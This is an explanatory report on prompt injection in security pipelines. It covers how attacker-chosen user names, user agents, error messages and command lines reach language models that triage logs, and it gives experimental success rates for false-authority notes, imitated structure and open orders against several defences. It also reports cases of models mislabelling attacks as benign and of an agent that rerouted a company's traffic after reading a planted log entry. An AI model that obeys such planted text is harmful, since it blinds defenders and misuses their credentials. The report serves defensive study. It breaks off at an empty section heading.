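# Prompt injection in security pipelines: how attacker-written commands, logs and files steer language models, and how far normalisation and gating limit it

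## Language models in security work and the problem of prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model. An outsider writes text that ends up in the model's input, and the model follows it as if it came from the people who run the software. Any program that feeds strangers' text to a model has this problem, whether it sorts email, browses the web or screens job applications. The problem is acute for security teams because the text they most need to read comes from their attackers. Intruders choose the web addresses they request, the user names they try and the files they leave behind, and the defenders' machines record all of it. A language model that reads these records to judge whether an attack took place is therefore reading input that the attacker partly wrote.

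### What a security team watches

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Much of its evidence comes from logs, the records that programs keep of their own activity. A web server writes a line for each request, with the time, the sender's address, the page requested and whatever name the visitor's browser gave for itself. A login server records attempted user names, including those from failed logins. Endpoint monitoring uses a small program on each laptop or server to report which processes start, with what command line, and which files and network addresses they touch. Vendors sell this as endpoint detection and response (EDR), and many EDR products can also act, for instance by stopping a process or cutting a machine off from the network.

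There are too many logs for people to read, so a SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers them in one searchable store and runs rules over them. When a rule matches, for example on fifty failed logins followed by a successful one, the SIEM raises an alert. An analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether it is a false alarm, something to investigate or an incident that needs an immediate response. A security pipeline is the whole chain of programs that collect, store, analyse and act on evidence of attacks.

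False alarms take up much of an analyst's day. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reported that 94.1% of AI-related SOC alerts were noise and 5.8% pointed to genuine risks, and that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026. These figures may not hold for other kinds of alert, but they help explain why a SOC would want to automate the first reading of alerts.

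### What the models do, and how they receive their work

Products such as Microsoft Security Copilot apply a language model to SIEM, endpoint and cloud data. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes the common design, in which a program retrieves a batch of logs or alerts, places them in the model's input, and asks for a classification, a summary or a recommended response. Analysts also give models suspicious scripts and program code and ask what the code does. In some deployments a person decides how to act on the model's answer, but in others the answer triggers the response directly, so a wrong answer can close an alert or change a firewall.

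A prompt is the text a model receives for one answer. It usually starts with a system prompt, which gives the developer's standing instructions, such as "you are a security analyst; label each event benign, suspicious or malicious". The user's question and any material the program has fetched come next. The model only produces text, but developers can let it make tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out (for example, by searching logs or running a shell command), and the result goes back into the prompt. An agent is a model that works this way over several steps, choosing each step based on the last result.

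Smith (2026), in *Gravwell AI Security Agents Have One Hard Limit*, describes such an agent at work in the data centres of Gravwell, a log-analysis company. When an alert fires at three in the morning, the agent runs a restricted set of queries, collects some context and posts a plain-language plan for the analyst before the paging system wakes anyone. The job is modest but useful. Each query adds more logged text to the agent's prompt.

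### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that makes a language model deviate from its operator's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, typing into the chat window. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in data that the model will read later, without interacting with the system. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The recruiter, who is the model's user, sees nothing odd.

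The programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that a sentence submitted for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 drop the translation and print something else. Adding a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks did not help. Within days, Twitter users were making a recruitment company's automatic reply bot say whatever they liked. Willison has since pointed to a Twitter user who had used the term that May, though later accounts often credit Willison with coining it. The security company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Preamble had found it in classification tasks, the kind of work a SOC gives a model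 in triage.

Kai Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to retrieved content in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They observed that models inside applications were taking in arbitrary outside text and could call other programs, so an attacker could reach a user's model remotely. They demonstrated attacks on applications they had built for the purpose and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Security logs are a special case that is more convenient for the attacker, who must wait for a model to fetch a planted web page, whereas a SOC, as Pandey and Bhujang note, records hostile traffic by design.

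Jailbreaking, a term that overlaps with these, means getting a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as the attacker's way into the prompt and jailbreaking as a separate, later step, needed only if the model would otherwise refuse. The distinction matters in a SOC, where an attacker may only want the model to write the word "benign". The model writes that word routinely and isn't trained to refuse it, so the attacker needs no jailbreak.

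The practical harm from prompt injection is harder to establish than its prominence suggests. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in OWASP (2026), its August list for language-model applications, as it had in both earlier editions. This ranking was the first to also draw on incident records. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. The incident record made up a quarter of the weighting, and a vote of practitioners made up the rest. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

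That may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried it yet, or if victims recorded their incidents by the result, such as leaked data, without tracing the cause. Criminal interest appears to be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. How the models work is a stronger reason to take the problem seriously than the incident record.

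### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a well-understood software flaw. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a visitor by pasting the typed user name into a query, between quotation marks. If the name itself contains a quotation mark, the quoted part ends early and the database runs what follows as a command. In Willison's example, the command deletes the table of users.

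Programmers can stop this with a parameterised query. The program supplies a query containing a placeholder and passes the name separately, so the database, or the software in front of it, handles the name as a value, whatever characters it contains.

Shell command injection works in much the same way. A shell is the program that runs typed commands on an operating system. If a web page for testing connections pastes a visitor's text into a command line, the visitor can add a second command by typing the character that separates commands. The usual fix is for the program to start the testing tool directly and pass the visitor's text as a single argument, so no shell scans it for separators.

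Both repairs work because SQL and shell languages have exact rules for where a command ends and a value begins, and a programmer can use those rules to keep untrusted text on the value side. A language model has no such rules. Software splits the entire prompt into tokens (short pieces of text, each with a number), and the model computes what is likely to come next from all of them. Developers put markers between the system prompt, the user's message and fetched data, and they train models to favour the system prompt. But that preference is a learned tendency, and the right wording can override it.

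In September 2022 Willison hoped for a model interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that OpenAI already offered a model with two such slots, and that text in the data slot could still hijack it. By April 2023 he thought the idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the model designs of the time.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took the same position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". He describes the main defences (detecting injections, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking the data as data) as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He concludes that prompt injection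 may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing, paraphrases the current OWASP entry as making a similar point, that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

Brodt and colleagues instead object that the analogy understates the damage. SQL injection generally harms a database, while an injected model can misuse anything the application can reach, and can even run code on the machine if it has a shell. Their comparison also shows that the attacks differ in predictability. Databases and shells are deterministic, so a given injection against a given system either works or fails, but a model's response varies, so researchers report how often an attack works.

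The analogy is still useful because the root cause in all three cases is a failure to keep instructions apart from data. A security engineer who knows SQL injection will spot the danger in a SOC's prompt at once, but would be wrong to expect the same cure.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests an older idea, the confused deputy, as a better guide. A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own authority on an outsider's behalf. Norm Hardy describes the incident behind the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that rented out computer time had a compiler, a program that translates code, and users could choose a file for its debugging notes. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. One user chose the billing file for the debugging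 notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

Every program had worked as intended. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and could not specify whose authority it was using for a particular write. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants access to it. Users who had no right to the billing file would have had no token for it to give the compiler.

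A SOC agent is in the same position as the compiler because it holds the organisation's credentials and reads text from outsiders. In *The firewall blocked the attack*, Churchill (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Tenet in August 2026. A firewall blocked a hostile web request and logged it. An agent later read the log, followed the instructions in it, and redirected the company's web and email traffic. One leading coding agent did so in nine of ten attempts.

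Hardy could fix his compiler because its two jobs were separate pieces of code, and each could have its own token. A model processes the operator's request and the outsider's text in the same computation, so David C calls models "inherently confusable" and recommends that designers limit what a fooled model can do. He repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and another developer that while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This is demanding but workable for an email assistant. In a SOC, intruders write so much of the evidence that following the rule literally would leave an agent with almost no powers while it reads, and designers who want automatic response have to find a way around that.

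### Measuring attacks and defences

A few measures recur throughout this research, and one example illustrates them. Suppose a detector checks 200 log entries, 120 from attacks and 80 harmless, the mix that Pandey and Bhujang used. It flags 102 of the attack entries and 8 of the harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector catches: 102 of 120, or 85%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless entries that it wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
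- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct: 102 of 110, or about 93%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 0.89, where 1 would be perfect.

An F1 of 0.89 depends heavily on the mix of attacks and benign entries. If the same detector screened 100,000 entries containing the same 120 attacks, its recall would still be 85% and its false-positive rate 10%, but it would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms alongside 102 correct ones. Precision would fall to 1% and F1 to 0.02. Real logs are much closer to this mix than to a balanced test set, so a filter's false-positive rate often determines whether a SOC can use it.

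Injection success rate is the share of attempts in which planted text changes the output as the attacker wants. Studies define success differently. For triage, Pandey and Bhujang count the malicious entries that the model labels benign. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with no defence mislabelled 82 of 120 (68%). For summaries, they also count outputs that leave the attack out, so the two rates measure somewhat different failures. With 120 attempts, the margin of error on their main figures is about seven to nine percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank two defences that differ by five points.

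How useful a given success rate is to an attacker depends on the goal. An intruder who wants an agent to take one harmful action needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, at least one of fifty will succeed about 92% of the time. To stay hidden, however, an intruder needs every trace to pass. If each entry has a 68% chance of passing, five independent entries will all pass only about 15% of the time. Real attempts are seldom independent, since wording that works once will probably work again on a similar entry, so the 92% is likely too high and the 15% too low.

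## How attacker text gets from a request or command line into the prompt

An injection success rate measures how often planted text works once it reaches the model. In a working SOC, the text must first pass through several programs that may shorten, rewrite or drop it. Suppose an outsider tries to log in to a company's Windows server over the network and types *the picnic has moved to Tuesday* as the user name. The server refuses the login because no such account exists.

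### Recording the failure

Windows records the refusal as event 4625. According to Microsoft's *4625(F): An account failed to log on*, a computer logs this event for any failed logon. The entry has 21 named data fields, none of them for the password. They include the network address of the attempt, a status code for why it failed, and the account name given, which contains the picnic sentence.

Windows can record long user names and domains from failed logins. Tom Neaves, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, had read that user names could have at most 20 characters. In LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, he describes sending 120 characters as the user name and another 120 as the domain, the field for the network an account belongs to. All 240 appeared in the event, and he did not look for the upper limit. The 20-character rule presumably applies to accounts that administrators create, whereas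 a failed login can name an account that never existed.

Logging programs do alter some characters. Event 4625 is stored as XML, which uses angle brackets to mark the edges of fields, so Windows has to write a typed bracket as a code. According to the Apache web server's documentation, visitors could insert control characters into its log before version 1.3.25. A line break, for example, could make one request look like two. Apache now writes such characters as visible codes, a practice called escaping.

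Escaping rules vary between programs and have gaps. In *literal \t (x09) in mod_log_config*, Erik C complained that Suricata, a network monitor, wrote a tab as one code where Apache's documentation gave another. Acunetix describes a flaw in Apache 2.4.63 and earlier, CVE-2024-47252, in which neither of two components escaped certain text from the visitor. Escaping protects the structure of the log. Even perfect escaping would leave the picnic sentence unchanged, because it contains only letters and spaces, which do not threaten that structure.

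### Parsing and storage

A collector forwards the event to a parser, which copies each part into a field under the SIEM's own naming scheme. This is easy for Windows events, whose fields already have names. An SSH server, which handles remote logins on Linux, typically writes a line of free text, and the parser must find the user name by its position or the words around it. If the name contains spaces, the parser may keep only the first word and misplace the rest. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and acknowledge that truncation and parser errors in real ones could help or hurt an injection.

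Parsers also decode text. A space in a web address is encoded as `%20`, and a parser that restores the spaces turns the encoded string back into a readable sentence.

Some parsers discard text altogether. Elastic, which makes a widely used log store, describes a pipeline that extracts one setting from a configuration file, converts it to a number and removes the original message before storage. The team did this to keep login tokens out of the store, but it would also remove planted prose. It works because the team wanted only a number. Many SIEMs keep the original line beside the parsed fields so that investigators can check it. If a parser in one of these systems cuts the user name to 20 characters, the full name remains in the original line. Pandey and Bhujang include the raw message in their list of attacker-controlled fields.

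Once the SIEM has stored the event, the sentence can remain there for months until somebody searches for failed logins. Other pipelines have no such delay. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes one built around a decoy, a storage area on Amazon's cloud that no legitimate user has reason to access. Amazon's CloudTrail service records each access, another service forwards the record to a program that groups related events, and a queue delivers the group to an agent. A report is ready in four to five minutes, without an analyst typing a query.

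### Retrieval and the prompt

The query determines whether the model sees the sentence. A query that counts failed logins from each address returns numbers without the sentence, while one that retrieves the failed logins themselves includes it. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues followed an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o as it investigated a fault in a test application. The agent spent its first four steps on measurements such as memory use and reached the planted text at the fifth, when it fetched the web server's logs.

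Some products instead search for the stored excerpts most similar in meaning to the analyst's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested this method with five small open models over 2,250 runs, planting text in the user agent, the text a visitor's browser sends to identify itself. In two of the nine set-ups, every attack failed because the search never fetched the planted entry, but the models' answers alone would have suggested that the models had resisted.

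The number of logs did not reliably predict what the search would retrieve. The search did not retrieve an entry disguised as a security event from among 50 logs but retrieved it every time from among 100, though the models still ignored it. The attack worked best in batches of ten logs, where a single planted entry succeeded in 60.4% of runs. This should concern a SOC because analysts routinely narrow searches to a handful of suspicious events.

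Finally, software assembles the prompt. In the simplest design that Pandey and Bhujang tested, a program flattens each log into pairs such as `username=the picnic has moved to Tuesday` and joins them into the user's message. Windows used XML to separate the name from the other fields, but here only an equals sign and the next field's name set it apart, so the model has to infer where the value ends. An agent receives the same material as a tool result. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima shows that the protocol linking his agent to an investigation tool wraps the results in a structured message, but their content is still text.

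### The SpiderLabs test and Microsoft's reply

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes how Neaves tested the whole route, from hostile text in a request or login attempt to a model's summary of the logs. He tested a web server, an SSH server and a Windows machine, each with a different, unnamed model and a short system prompt telling it to summarise logs for security analysts. He planted the text in the user agent and, separately, the requested address for the web server, and in failed logins for the other two. In every case the text told the model to misstate where the activity came from, and the model did so in its summary.

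The Windows summary wrongly attributed the failed login to a workstation called PAYROLL at a false network address. It listed the account as "Administrator" with no domain and omitted the planted words, so an analyst who read only the summary would have seen no sign of tampering. It also recommended reviewing the false address for malicious activity. Neaves imagined the analyst investigating payroll while the real attack continued elsewhere.

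LevelBlue's *SpiderLabs Blog* published the first account on 5 September 2025, withholding the Windows details, and the full version on 29 January 2026. Before releasing those details, Neaves contacted Microsoft in case it had overlooked the length of the two fields. Microsoft's security response centre replied that the issue did not meet its published threshold for immediate servicing.

The reply concerned how Windows records names, and there is a reasonable case for it. Cutting unfamiliar names at 20 characters would destroy evidence, and the same trick worked through the user agent, where Neaves notes that the web standard sets no maximum length. Still, 20 characters would leave little room for an instruction, so a shorter field would have blocked most uses of this route. Neaves calls his tests proofs of concept and shows one response for each, which establishes that the route works but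 not how often.

### The fields an outsider can fill

An attacker-controlled field is a part of a log, command or file whose content an outsider can choose. Manivannan and Alharthi distinguish between fields that the cloud provider derives and fields that the client supplies, such as file names and user agents. The provider copies the client's values word for word, and they think it should, because editing the evidence would make the log less useful to investigators. Some fields, such as network addresses, fall between the two. Pasquini and colleagues class these addresses as values an attacker can influence only within a fixed format, which leaves no room for a sentence.

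Error messages are easy to overlook as a source of attacker text because the application appears to have written them. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that applications usually copy the input that caused an error into the message. Any user who can trigger an error can therefore put text in the log without access to the company's cloud account.

| Field | How an outsider fills it | What limits the text | Why analysts read it |
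|---|---|---|---|
| User name | Attempts a login | Depends on the system; at least 120 characters in Windows event 4625 | Shows which accounts the attacker tried |
| User agent | Sends a web request | No maximum in the web standard, though servers set their own | Can identify a scanning tool |
| Web address | Requests a page, real or invented | Server limits; spaces travel as codes | May contain the attack itself |
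| DNS name (the name a computer looks up to find a network address) | Looks up a name, or gets a victim's machine to do it | About 250 characters, in parts of up to 63 | Can reveal malware contacting its operator |
| Error message | Sends input the application cannot handle | However much input the application copies | Shows what caused the failure |
| Email header | Sends a message | Subject lines allow free prose | Shows the claimed sender and the route |
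| Cloud file name | Uploads or requests a file | 1,024 bytes on Amazon's S3 storage | Shows what the intruder looked for |
| Process command line | Runs a program on a machine | Usually thousands of characters | Shows what the intruder told the program to do |

Any stranger can use most of these routes. But to use the command line, an attacker must already be running programs on the machine or have tricked a user into running them.

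How much planted text reaches the logs depends on the application. Pasquini and colleagues ran an automated tool against a test social network, and its 120 requests left 29 log records containing the planted text. A request for a page that did not exist put the text in both the address and the referring-page field of the log line. An attacker could not have counted the 29 records without access to the logs.

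These counts come from a test application, and a production SIEM adds its own parsers and storage rules. John Seymour of Salesforce studied a production SIEM in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for DEF CON 34, the August 2026 hacker conference in Las Vegas. He catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion, then tested whether text in each one reached and steered the agents built on top of the SIEM. This is the right design because it distinguishes cases where the pipeline dropped the field from cases where the model received the text and resisted it. But the poster's abstract names no surviving fields and gives no rates, so there are no published figures on how often such text reaches or steers the agents.

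In *The Weight of Evidence*, a companion poster from Microsoft, Wilson altered exactly one piece of evidence per trial and found that a single attacker-controlled field could change a triage agent's verdict. A pipeline that removes most planted text may therefore still be misled by the text that remains.

### Three readings of one command

Command text is a special carrier because it has three readers. Take a harmless line from a script:

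`touch "the picnic has moved.txt" # bring a blanket`

The shell runs this line by starting `touch`, which creates an empty file if none exists, and passing it the quoted words as a file name. It attaches no meaning to those words and ignores the comment after the `#`. An analyst reads the line as evidence that somebody created a file, and the name and comment may hint at who did it. A language model can also recognise the command, but it reads the file name and comment as English too, and the comment is an instruction to bring a blanket.

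The shell's rules separate commands from data, but they don't protect the model, which also reads the text that the shell never executes. An attacker can also put prose in an argument that a program stores or ignores. Nakajima's demonstrations used the arguments of scheduled tasks, which are commands that Windows runs at set times.

The text that reaches the model depends on what the monitor recorded. The shell strips the comment before it starts `touch`, so a record of started processes will show the file name but not the comment. A log of the script's full text will show both. If a program passes the whole line to a new shell as an argument, that shell's process record will also show both.

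An English sentence is harder to treat as suspicious in a command than in a user name, because administrators write comments and give files long names. A rule that flagged every sentence would flag many legitimate commands. Removing quoted text is also risky, because a quoted string can be code that another program will run. Source code and malware files raise the same problem and have far more room for prose.

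### Why blocking and deleting fall short

The sentence in the picnic login entered the log because the server blocked the login. Pasquini and colleagues relied on failed requests because well-designed applications record them in enough detail for someone to investigate. Apache can be set to log the user agent only for certain errors, so that a rejected request leaves more of the visitor's text in the log than a successful one. Firewalls keep similar records. In Tenet's firewall demonstration, known as GhostJacking, the planted text was in the user agent of the blocked request, SC Media reported.

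Blocking requests can also bring their text to the model sooner, because a burst of failures raises an alert that prompts an agent to fetch the records behind it. Pasquini and colleagues found that their malformed requests were usually enough both to plant the text and to trigger the agent.

Deleting the fields would keep attacker text out of the prompt, but it would also remove evidence that investigators could use. Microsoft advises that several failed logins in a row with bad user names can mean an attacker is testing which accounts exist. A count of the failures would be enough to show that, but the names give further clues. A run of `admin`, `test` and `guest` looks like an automated scan, while the names of twelve former employees suggest that the attacker has an old staff list. Pasquini and colleagues argue that engineers diagnosing faults rarely need text written by users. That may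 well be true of faults, but in an intrusion the text in a web address may be the only record of what the attacker tried.

Manivannan and Alharthi group events into sessions using only fields that the provider derives, so text planted by an attacker cannot affect which events their agent investigates together. To explain what the intruder did, the agent still needs file names and user agents, which attackers can write. The researchers specify length limits, escaping and surrounding markers for those fields, but say their prototype has none of these.

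## How planted text changes verdicts and summaries of logs

To succeed, planted text that reaches the prompt must still change what the model writes. Pandey and Bhujang assume an outside attacker who can send traffic to a company's public servers and knows that a language model reads the logs at some point, but has never seen the prompt. The model in their study has no tools, so the attacker cannot make it run a command or delete evidence, and can only try to influence its written judgement. The attacker wants the model to label a real attack benign, leave the attack out of an incident summary, or recommend that nobody act.

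### Four kinds of steering

Pandey and Bhujang sort planted text into four kinds. The oldest is the open order, which tells the model to disregard its instructions and give a particular answer. Goodside demonstrated one against GPT-3 in 2022. Developers make models useful by training them on huge numbers of instructions paired with good responses. Open orders exploit this training, because an instruction inside a log entry looks much like one in a user's question.

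Other planted text makes a false claim of authority. It is written as a note from an administrator, or someone else with authority, and states that the security team has already approved the entry. Genuine notes like this are common in a SOC, because companies hire testers to attack their own servers and analysts mark known scanners as harmless so that colleagues don't investigate them needlessly. A good analyst takes such notes into account, and so does a model that uses context well. But a forged note can contain the same words as a genuine one, and nothing in the log line shows who wrote it.

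With imitated structure, an attacker copies the marks that a program puts around its data. The log entry appears to end early, and the text after it looks like the next part of the document, such as an analyst's finished verdict. This technique is the most similar to SQL injection, where a quotation mark ends the value too soon. Well-built software stops outsiders from producing the reserved markers that separate the parts of a prompt, but the tags that a SOC's own program puts around each log field are ordinary characters that anyone can type.

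The fourth kind is text made to look encoded or machine-generated so that it gets past filters that search for suspicious words. Pandey and Bhujang's version carried the label of a common encoding, but the words after the label were plain English.

### The experiment

In a study published in May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI had released in July 2024. For each condition, a program generated 200 log entries from templates, with field names and attack types borrowed from two public datasets of network traffic. Of the 200 entries, 120 recorded attacks, including SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords, and DNS tunnelling, which smuggles data out in name lookups. The program added planted text to one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field in each attack entry and left the 80 benign entries unchanged. The model then labelled each entry, summarised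 it or recommended a response.

They ran every kind of steering on every task under four set-ups, which makes 48 conditions:

- **No defence.** The program joins the fields into the user's message, and the system prompt only gives the model its role.
- **Labelled fields.** Tags mark each field, and the system prompt states that their contents are untrusted data, not instructions.
- **Keyword scrubber.** The program labels the fields and also replaces likely injection wording with a marker before the model reads it.
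- **Constrained output.** The program labels the fields and restricts the answer to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

Openly stated orders flipped no labels, with or without a defence. They succeeded slightly more often on the other tasks, with rates of at most 15% on summaries and 9% on recommendations. Text made to look encoded failed in all twelve conditions. The table gives the share of attack entries on which the other two kinds of attack succeeded.

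| Defence | Labels: false authority | Labels: imitated structure | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: imitated structure | Recommendations: false authority | Recommendations: imitated structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Labelled fields | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Keyword scrubber | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Constrained output | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

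The study has no condition without planted text. This would normally be a serious gap, since a weak model might miss many attacks unaided, but the conditions with encoded-looking text partly fill it. GPT-4o-mini recognised essentially every attack in those conditions, so most of the failures in the table must come from the planted text rather than from an inability to detect attacks. The same result is weak evidence about text that an attacker has really encoded, because the model had nothing to decode. The encoded-looking text also contained a direct command, and direct commands were already failing to steer the model without the disguise.

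Labelling the fields took little effort and cut the success of false authority in the labelling task from 68% to 15%. It had no measurable effect on imitated structure in that task. The difference between the scrubber's 22% and field labelling's 15% is within the study's margin of seven to nine points.

The 33% for constrained output is 18 points above the figure for labelled fields, a larger gap than chance would easily produce. The two set-ups differ only in the restriction on the answer, so the restriction itself seems to have made things worse. Pandey and Bhujang instead compare constrained output with the scrubber, which removes some forged titles before the model reads them. Constrained output leaves those titles in, but so do labelled fields alone, so this can't explain the gap between the two. Perhaps a model that has to pick one word follows the forged note when, with room to write,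 it would have hedged about the suspicious entry. A SOC that forces its model to answer from a short list shouldn't assume that this makes the answer harder to steer.

### Reading the averages

Pandey and Bhujang report that average success across all tasks and kinds of steering fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with labelled fields, 13.2% with the scrubber and 11.8% with constrained output. They tested constrained output without the scrubber. Combining the two might work better than either alone, but the study did not measure this.

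Half of the conditions behind each average are open orders and encoded-looking text, which had success rates at or near zero and which an attacker would soon stop using. Averaging only false authority and imitated structure gives 50.5%, 33.2%, 22.5% and 23.5%. The defences still more than halve the success rate, but constrained output no longer does better than the scrubber, and nearly a quarter of attempts succeed against the best defence.

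Even those numbers are less certain than the margin of error implies, because the margin allows for a different sample of 120 log entries but not for different wording in the planted text. Pandey and Bhujang used a few representative texts for each kind. If another forged note were twice as convincing, the result could move by far more than nine points. They included benign entries to guard against a defence that calls everything malicious, but they give no false-positive rates, so how these defences affect ordinary triage is unknown. They call the results a snapshot of one model at one time.

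### Why summaries fail more often than labels

Labelling a log entry is a single decision, and an obvious SQL injection attempt is strong evidence for one answer. A summary requires many smaller decisions about which facts matter, which to leave out and how firmly to state the rest, and planted text can influence several of these without making the model call an attack harmless.

The task may matter in another way too. Imitated structure succeeded on 17% of undefended labels and 96% of undefended summaries, a much larger gap than false authority produced. To label an entry, a model must reach its own verdict, whereas a summary reports the document's conclusion, which here the attacker has supplied. In the example that Pandey and Bhujang print, the log contained an unmistakable SQL injection attempt followed by a forged ending and a benign verdict, and GPT-4o-mini wrote that the entry showed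 "routine application traffic".

Some of the gap comes from the scoring, since a summary can also fail by omitting the attack. But this can't explain most of the gap, because the encoded-looking text caused no failures under the same scoring.

Pandey and Bhujang's figures suggest that a simple monitor that raises a warning whenever the model calls an entry benign would miss most successful attacks on summaries. With no defence, false authority spoiled 49% of summaries, but only 7% of all summaries carried an explicit benign label, so the monitor would catch about one failure in seven. Imitated structure spoiled 96% of summaries, and none carried the label.

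Their printed example fits poorly with their count of explicit labels, because the summary says that the entry had been "classified as benign". The count must therefore use a stricter test than a search for the word, and a plain word search would do somewhat better than these figures imply. It would still miss a summary that leaves the attack out. The Windows summary in LevelBlue's test would also have passed a word search, because it reported a failed login and recommended an investigation, although of the wrong machine. To catch such errors, a monitor has to compare the summary with the logs, for instance by checking that every alert raised by the SIEM's own rules also appears in the summary.

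Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model cite the specific fields that support any benign judgement. This would help most against false authority, because an analyst who saw that the only evidence of an entry's approval was the visitor's browser name would know to distrust it. They also suggest barring the model from recommending inaction unless software can check the supporting evidence, and having a person review the case before anyone drops an escalation.

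Recommendations failed less often than summaries, at no more than 39%, but a wrong recommendation affects the response more directly. An analyst can still open the logs after reading a vague summary, whereas a recommendation of "no action required" gives the analyst a reason not to.

### A simulated analyst that predicted the wrong attacks

Testing on live models costs money and their answers can change from month to month, so researchers sometimes use a simulator instead. Pandey and Bhujang built a small program that predicts whether an attack will succeed, given the kind of steering, the defence and the task. They based its success rates on earlier published work on prompt injection, then compared its predictions with GPT-4o-mini's behaviour in all 48 conditions.

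The simulator predicted attack success poorly. For undefended labels, it predicted that open orders would succeed 92% of the time, but they never did. The correlation between predicted and real success rates, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations. Its predictions were off by an average of 30, 27 and 22 percentage points, respectively. Always predicting that no attack would work would have been more accurate, with average errors of about 13, 26 and 13 points.

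The program did predict one important condition accurately, giving 95% for imitated structure on undefended summaries against an observed 96%. The older literature was therefore a fair guide to one attack and useless for another, and nobody could have known which without running the model. A SOC that tests its defences only with open orders, because those are the famous attacks, would make the same mistake and conclude that its model was safe.

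### Why training weakened open orders first

OpenAI started training its models to rank instructions by source after the papers that informed the simulator were published and before GPT-4o-mini was released. Wallace and colleagues proposed this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. It ranks the system prompt first, then the user's message, then fetched material such as web pages and tool results. The developer builds many training prompts in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked text. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a more recent dataset for this training.

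Open orders suit this method very well because a developer can produce them in bulk, their wording is distinctive, and the right response is nearly always to carry on with the original task. Pandey and Bhujang likewise think GPT-4o-mini resisted the best-known wording because that wording is a familiar target of safety training.

False authority is harder to train against because the right response depends on whether the note is genuine, a fact about the company that the prompt may not contain. A developer could train a model to distrust every note that claims authority, but the model would then raise alarms about approved tests and known scanners, and analysts would complain. Imitated structure interferes with the model's attempt to work out where the data ends, which it has to do before it can rank anything.

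In the undefended set-up, the program also handicapped the model by putting the logs in the user's message, which gave an attacker's text the user's rank. Even a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would have had some reason to obey that text. Passing logs as tool results would give them the lowest rank, which is appropriate, but models do not follow the hierarchy reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations of commercial models in which the hierarchy proved brittle, and argues that a model can internally give more weight to a lower-ranked request than to the system prompt.

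Developers have since turned to training models against attacks that other software generates. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI found a new class of attack on its browser agent in internal tests and released a model trained to resist such attacks. OpenAI also warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was using GPT-Red, an attacking model that learns by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

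*OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that attackers are moving from crude orders planted in web pages to attacks that resemble social engineering, the manipulation of human staff. False claims of authority are among the oldest social engineering tricks. If that account is right, attackers are moving towards the kinds of steering that training has weakened least.

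### Whether better models will end the problem

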